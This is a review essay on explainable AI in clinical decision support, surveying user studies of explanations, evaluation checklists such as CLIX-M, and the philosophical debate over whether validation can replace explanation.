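Jackson and colleagues excluded studies with fewer than 30 clinicians because results from so few were unlikely to hold for clinicians in general. Ud Din and colleagues included such studies but rated 31 of their 51 studies as having a high risk of bias and only eight as having a low risk. By their description, none of those eight showed that an explanation raised diagnostic accuracy above what clinicians achieved with the prediction alone. Rezaeian and colleagues gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of a breast cancer model, and the clinicians' accuracy fell. Carlile and colleagues introduced a model with heatmaps into a working emergency department during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses.

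Ud Din and colleagues see more promise in explanations that use examples or medical concepts than in heatmaps. The evidence they rate highest for examples is a study by Mertes and colleagues, in which 118 people preferred counterfactual images to LIME and another attribution method. But the participants were not medical experts, and they rated understanding, trust and satisfaction. The ultrasound study also used examples and had mixed results. In a smaller study, Cabitza and colleagues showed ten clinicians evidence both for and against a diagnosis, much as Miller recommends, and found that accuracy improved.

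Both reviews contain warnings about over-reliance. Jackson and colleagues found three studies in which explanations reduced clinicians' performance when the AI was wrong. Only six of the 51 studies in Ud Din's review explicitly tested safety, such as whether clinicians accepted wrong predictions. Two found that explanations helped, two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. The review also describes an experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues that fell outside its criteria because people had designed the explanations by hand. In 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists, heatmaps did not reduce reliance on incorrect suggestions, with or without numerical details.

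Some evidence, however, suggests that explanations can support appropriate reliance. Two of Jackson's studies found that explanations increased acceptance of correct advice, and two found that they lowered trust when the advice was wrong. In another study, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI was uncertain, whereas junior clinicians gained most in the insulin study. Clinicians' opinions of how useful an explanation is are also an unreliable guide to its effect on their performance, since one study found that experts who considered explanations useful performed worse.

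Only one study in the review compared whether the clinician or the AI should give an opinion first, and it found better performance when the AI went first. That counts against always making clinicians commit to an answer before they see the model's, although one study can't settle the question for every task.

### What a good test should include

Authors have begun to write standards for this research. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, list 14 items under four headings:

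- **Purpose:** what the explanation is for.
- **Clinical attributes:** whether it is relevant to the task, coherent with medical knowledge and actionable. Clinicians rate each of these on a four-point scale.
- **Decision attributes:** how correct, certain and stable it is, and whether it captures causes.
- **Model attributes:** what it reveals about bias and errors in the model, and what its limitations are.

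Brankovic and colleagues recommend asking several experts. They also recommend keeping the three clinical ratings separate, because an explanation can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a long hospital stay may be relevant to a patient's risk of getting worse, but a clinician can't act on it. To test stability, they suggest repeating the explanation with different samples of the data or retrained models and reporting how much the feature ranking changes.

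The checklist would catch some weak explanations before they are used on patients. But none of its 14 items requires researchers to compare clinicians' decisions with and without the explanation. Clinicians could rate a heatmap as relevant, coherent and actionable, and still accept more of the model's errors because of it. The ratings also favour explanations that match what clinicians already believe, which would include the constrained explanations from He.

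The FDA scientists' framework calls for this comparison. Lago and colleagues hold that only studies with medical professionals can show whether an explanation is useful, and suggest having these professionals do the same task with and without the explanation. A useful explanation should make them more accurate or faster. Speed alone is a doubtful measure, because clinicians will also be faster if they stop checking the model's answers. The framework also includes a standard report card on which developers describe the intended users and task, the known failures of the explanation method, and the design of any user study. Lago and colleagues did not test usefulness in their own demonstration with mammograms.

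Jackson and colleagues recommend measuring clinicians' attitudes, their actions, and the performance of the clinician, the AI and the two together. Only five of the 45 studies they reviewed covered attitudes, actions and performance. They also want researchers to follow clinicians over time, which only one study had done, and to test systems in real clinical settings, which only two had done. To measure appropriate reliance, researchers would also have to include enough cases in which the model is wrong and report those cases separately.

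Lago and colleagues expect people to justify a threshold for usefulness for each application, and don't set one themselves. For the ultrasound model, someone would have to decide whether an average gain of a day or two is worthwhile if four in ten clinicians do worse.

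## Whether validation can replace explanation

The neurosurgeons and the sonographers did better with a model's prediction, and an explanation added little. Some philosophers, lawyers and physicians conclude that hospitals should stop asking for explanations of individual outputs and ask for better proof that a system works. Holm calls this the Validation View. It holds that a clinician is justified in using a system's output if the system has passed the tests required of drugs and medical devices. The rival Explanation View also requires a post hoc explanation of why the system produced that output.

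### The comparison with drugs

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for accuracy over explanation in 2019. Physicians gave aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is yet sure why lithium stabilises mood. Explanations have also sometimes misled physicians. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* gives a similar example. Dopamine makes patients produce more urine, so physicians gave it to protect the kidneys, but trials later linked it to more kidney injury and more deaths.

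The argument has three premises:

1. Clinicians are justified in using a treatment that nobody can explain if good trials show that it works.
2. A diagnostic model resembles such a treatment in every way that matters to justification.
3. Requiring explanations leads to less accurate models or to explanations that mislead.

Critics rarely attack the first premise. The argument depends most on the second, because a model could do well in a trial and still differ from a drug in ways that matter. The third extends the argument from the claim that explanations are unnecessary to the claim that requiring them does harm. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless other benefits to patients make up for the lost accuracy.

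*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) provides much of the support for the third premise. The reasons a post hoc method gives need not be the ones that produced the output, so clinicians get a false sense that they understand the model. Babic and colleagues call this "ersatz understanding". Such reasons could also mislead investigators after a mistake. If regulators approved only models that a simple function can imitate well, developers might have to give up the most accurate models for images and genetic data.

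Even if this is true of every post hoc method, validation may still not be enough. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin also distrusts these methods, but she concludes that high-stakes decisions need interpretable models.

Babic and colleagues also compare medical AI to a "credence good", something people use because they trust whoever checked it. Many physicians don't know the trial results behind a drug they prescribe, but its FDA approval and the scrutiny of other experts give them good reason to use it. Physicians had less reason to trust most AI devices when the group wrote, because the FDA had cleared most of them as substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, usually without requiring a clinical trial. Babic and colleagues therefore want more trials, at least for riskier devices.

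### Computational reliabilism

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) reaches a similar view with a different argument. Suppose an opaque algorithm *A* classifies moles, and a second program *P* describes how size, shape and colour led to each label. To learn about *A* from *P*, a physician needs a reason to believe that *P* describes *A* correctly. But *P* is also opaque to the physician, and a third program that explained *P* would raise the same question. Durán and Jongsma conclude that transparency moves the problem of opacity without solving it.

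Under their alternative, computational reliabilism, a physician is justified in believing a result without knowing how the algorithm reached it if the physician has enough evidence from outside the algorithm that it is reliable. Grote lists four kinds of evidence: verification and validation, robustness tests, the record of earlier successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

The regress is a weaker objection to explanations than it seems. Developers can also test the explanation tool *P* from outside, for example by deleting the features it names and running the classifier *A* again. If outside evidence can justify trust in an opaque classifier, it can also justify trust in an opaque explanation tool. The argument is a good reason to test explanations before trusting them, but not to reject one that has passed.

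Grote objects that the theory is too vague to apply because it doesn't say how much evidence of each kind is enough. Its formal definition requires only that a reliable model is more likely to be right than an unreliable one, so a model that is right 60% of the time could qualify because its predecessor was right 55% of the time.

Durán and Jongsma argue that reliability can give a physician good reason to believe a result but is not a complete basis for acting on it, because the physician must still deliberate about what is desirable for the patient. Their position is therefore closer to Holm's than the names of the two camps suggest.

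### What a trial fixes and a new hospital changes

Randomisation makes the two groups in a drug trial alike on average, so a difference in their outcomes measures the drug's average effect. The tablet is the same in every hospital, and physicians often apply the result elsewhere if the trial included patients like theirs, though philosophers dispute how safe this is. Grote argues that results for an AI model generalise less well, because its performance can drop even in another hospital in the same city.

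The pneumonia model that read a ward marker shows why a trial might not catch this. Suppose the first hospital randomly assigns patients to care with or without the model. Because the model works there, the trial may well find, correctly, that it helps. But randomisation could not reveal that the model would fail at the second hospital, because the wards' marking habits were the same in both arms.

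*We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) points out two more differences between aspirin and algorithms. Aspirin's mechanism stays constant, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. How aspirin works is also a fact of nature, whereas "how algorithms work depends on us". Developers can therefore choose to build a more readable model.

These differences weaken the second premise, but a defender of validation can simply require a test on the new hospital's own patients. A precise test needs many patients, however. If the model detects 45 of 50 pneumonia cases, the measured detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 79% to 96%. If 1% of patients have pneumonia, the hospital needs about 5,000 patients to find those 50 cases. Until then, explanations may be some of the only local evidence. They are weak evidence because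 they often miss shortcuts that nobody suspects, but if heatmaps marked the same corner of many X-rays, the hospital would at least know what to test next.

### A recommendation to remove both breasts

Holm accepts that validation may be enough for some decisions, but argues for explanation in those that clinicians and patients make together. Evidence-based medicine combines the best research evidence with clinical expertise and the patient's values. Holm borrows an example from Bjerring and Busch's *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*. An opaque system ranks treatments for a patient with breast cancer, recommends removing both breasts and lists the side effects. The clinician can say that the system is accurate, but not why it predicts a better result from this operation than from the alternatives. Holm argues that the clinician and patient then lack what they need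 to deliberate.

Blackman and Veerapen (2025) argue in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* that a clinician who has other knowledge about the treatments can use it to give the patient a rationale. A clinician without such knowledge, they argue, couldn't assess the system's explanation either, and would be relying on the system's track record anyway.

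The dilemma leaves out a case in between, where the clinician could check a reason but would not have thought of it. Suppose the system ranked the operation first because of an inherited mutation. If the clinician were told this, they could check the patient's file and might find that nobody had tested for the mutation.

Some of the missing information would not come from a post hoc explanation. The "best" treatment could mean the longest survival or the best quality of life. Suppose the recommended operation gives a 95% chance of surviving ten years and a smaller one gives 94%. A system built to maximise survival would rank the larger operation first, but many patients would reasonably choose the smaller one. To discuss that choice, the patient needs both figures and the aim the developers set, and feature scores don't provide either. Holm makes the related point that no prediction can settle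 a treatment decision without the patient's values.

### Explanation as a means of control

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022), in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, call explainable AI "our main tool against loss of control". They want clinicians and developers to keep control of a technology that can spread quickly, be biased against some groups and fail when its data change. They see no need to choose between thorough testing and explanation. They also doubt the comparison with drugs, because medicine already requires more understanding of some tools than of others. For example, only specialists may operate an X-ray machine, because it can fail in ways that someone has to control.

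Control requires people to notice a fault and then override the output. Clinicians can override a model without an explanation. Whether explanations help them notice faults is an empirical question, and the results so far are poor. Heatmaps gave clinicians little or no protection against a model that Jabbour's team had deliberately biased. The case for explanations is stronger for developers, who can use them to discard a clinically implausible model before anyone tests it on patients. Cinà and colleagues say that the vast majority of models are discarded this way, but give no figures.

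### Interpretable models

An interpretable model would avoid ersatz understanding, because its explanation is its own calculation. Rudin also denies that such models have to be less accurate. According to Grote, she argues that better data and a more careful choice of features can close much of the gap.

Blackman and Veerapen reply with a mathematical argument. Let *F* be all the algorithms that could do a task, *E* the explainable ones among them, and *A*(*f*) the accuracy of an algorithm *f*. Then

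max over *E* of *A*(*f*) ≤ max over *F* of *A*(*f*)

The best explainable algorithm can equal the best algorithm overall but never beat it. A particular explainable model may still beat a particular opaque one, though, and hospitals always choose between particular models. Because developers have limited data, restricting a model can help by keeping it from fitting noise. Any loss in performance can also be tiny, as it was for MedicalPatchNet, a chest X-ray classifier that works patch by patch.

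Grote defends interpretable models, with conditions. Simple models such as regressions and decision trees are unlikely to match deep networks on medical images, so Grote favours networks with a readable part. For one such network, built by Barnett and colleagues, radiologists marked the edges of lesions on some of the training mammograms. The network learned prototypes from these marks, and training penalised it for using irrelevant parts of the image. In judging whether lesions were malignant, radiologists had an AUC of 0.91 and the model was about seven points lower. Grote could not tell how the model would compare with an unrestricted network, so any loss of performance from making it readable is unknown.

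If readable models turn out to be less accurate, Grote thinks the choice may depend on values, and would prefer a model that performs consistently across hospitals to one that does very well in some conditions and fails badly in others. But a readable model isn't necessarily consistent, so a hospital would still have to validate it.

If a system helps decide which patients get a scarce dialysis machine, Babic and colleagues would choose an interpretable model even if it were somewhat less accurate, because they think fairness may require rules that people can inspect in advance. *"Just" accuracy?* (2022) makes the same case for allocating medical resources in general. For a system that detects abnormal heart rhythms, however, Babic and colleagues would choose the more accurate black box.

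### Reasons to rely on this system here

Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, think both camps ask too much of simple technical measures. They borrow a comparison from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, in which a consent form reassures a patient before surgery only because the patient already trusts the institution of medicine, with its long training, licensing and oversight. Similarly, an accuracy score or a heatmap means little to clinicians who have no reason to trust the people behind the system.

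Theunissen and Browning propose giving clinicians institutional explanations, which cover what the developers were trying to achieve, how medical staff shaped the design, how the developers measured accuracy, and who will look for failures once the system is in use. A clinician who knows that a melanoma detector was trained mainly on images of light skin has a reason to be careful with darker skin that a heatmap would not provide. An institution can describe its own product too favourably, so its account can also be plausible without being true. Theunissen and Browning want audits, and want the institution to stay responsible for accuracy over time.

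Clinicians asked for something similar in interviews by researchers in Toronto in 2021 and 2022. The 16 participants were ten doctors, three nurses, two respiratory therapists and a machine-learning specialist. They discussed an invented case of a four-month-old baby with trisomy 18, a serious genetic condition, who was on a ventilator after heart surgery. A simulated model estimated a 60% chance that staff could remove the breathing tube without having to put it back within 48 hours. The participants then saw seven displays about the model and its prediction.

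The clinicians most consistently wanted to know how the model had performed on patients in their own unit. Nearly all would also have liked to know how it had reached its prediction, but many seemed to be asking out of curiosity. A few refused to accept a black box. Some couldn't tell whether the features in an explanation counted towards the 60% chance of success or the 40% chance of failure. Participants generally found the prediction credible, but nearly all decided to leave the tube in because they could do more to prepare the baby first. The case was hypothetical and most participants came from one hospital, so clinicians elsewhere may have other priorities.

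*Explaining decisions without explainability?* (McCradden and Stedman, 2024) argues that a clinician can make a reasonable and legally defensible decision without an explanation of the individual prediction. In the University of Adelaide's *Assessing what makes a reasonable decision with AI*, Stedman says reasonable judgements have always rested on all the available evidence, considered in light of the patient's situation. A clinician who left the baby's tube in could defend the decision by pointing to the baby's condition and the preparation still to do. This defence works as long as the model is one source of evidence among several. If its prediction outweighed everything else, the clinician would have to defend the prediction too.

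### Today's patient and future ones

*Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* argues that validation and explanation serve different purposes. A physician treating a patient today is justified in using the most accurate tool available, even if the reasoning behind it later proves wrong. Future patients need causal explanations because these help researchers predict what will happen in conditions the data did not cover. The paper concedes that accuracy justifies using a system for a group of patients but doesn't show when the system is wrong about an individual patient.

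An accuracy figure is also of little use if nobody knows exactly what the model predicts. The paper cites a review of models for acute kidney injury that found 44 different definitions of the condition. One criterion is that a patient produces too little urine over 12 hours. Developers can read this as less than 6 ml per kilogram in total, or as too little in every hour. Suppose the hourly limit is 0.5 ml per kilogram, and a patient produces 0.3 ml per kilogram in each of 11 hours and 1 ml per kilogram in the other. The total is 4.3 ml per kilogram, so the patient has a kidney injury on the first reading but not the second. Two models that use different readings could both be 90% accurate and disagree about this patient without either making an error.

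### Where the two sides talk past each other

Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable, and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. They object that many arguments for explanation treat a black box as if it made decisions by itself, or as if clinicians would use nothing else. Yoon and colleagues (2021), for example, argue for interpretability partly because models may begin to make high-risk decisions instead of clinicians. That is a good argument against an autonomous black box, which Blackman and Veerapen also oppose, but it has little bearing on one that advises a physician. A similar distinction applies in Quebec, where, according to *The Right to Explanation in AI*, physicians would probably have to explain a system if it alone made the decision.

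Some arguments for relying on accuracy confuse explaining how a disease or drug works with explaining a clinical decision. Blackman and Veerapen compare black boxes with idiopathic diagnoses, in which nobody knows the cause of the illness. But a physician who makes such a diagnosis can still give grounds that a black box leaves out, such as which findings led to it and which diseases the tests ruled out. Similarly, nobody knows how lithium acts on the brain, but a psychiatrist can say why a particular patient should take it.

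Blackman and Veerapen also rely on a clinician to weigh the model's output against everything else. But they cite evidence that clinicians struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones. They use this evidence to argue against explanations, but it also counts against relying on clinicians to catch a black box's errors.

Several of the remaining disagreements are empirical. Researchers can measure how much less accurate an interpretable model is on a given task, how well a model performs at a new hospital, and whether explanations help clinicians catch its errors. They can also measure how well clinicians do with each kind of model, which matters more than the model's accuracy alone. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) applies London's phrase "lethal prejudice" to the opposite preference, suggesting that favoring accurate black boxes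 may itself be a lethal prejudice if people use their outputs badly. Suppose clinicians are right 70% of the time by themselves. If they follow a black box that is 90% accurate in a random half of cases, they will be right 80% of the time. If they follow an interpretable model that is 85% accurate in 80% of cases, they will be right 82% of the time. Nobody can say which pattern is typical, but a trial could find out which one holds at a particular hospital.

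Trials can't settle what clinicians owe patients. Holm holds that clinicians who present evidence to a patient must be able to justify it, and so must understand it. Blackman and Veerapen reply that clinicians already weigh guidelines critically and remain responsible for their decisions, although about half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Da Silva, 2023) discusses a political version of Holm's demand, that people have a right to reasons for any decision that affects their vital interests. More accurate models would not satisfy someone who holds that view, nor would better explanations satisfy someone who thinks a physician's first duty is to get the diagnosis right.

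In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), two citizens' juries were more inclined to put accuracy ahead of explainability in health care than in other settings. One witness was a patient waiting for a kidney donor, so the jurors may have had in mind the kind of rationing for which Babic and colleagues want interpretable models. The juries' preference is a reason not to require explanations in every case, but it doesn't settle what a physician should tell a patient after a mistake. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* (2026) points out that UK clinicians have legal and professional duties to be open when a patient comes to harm, however accurate the system usually is.
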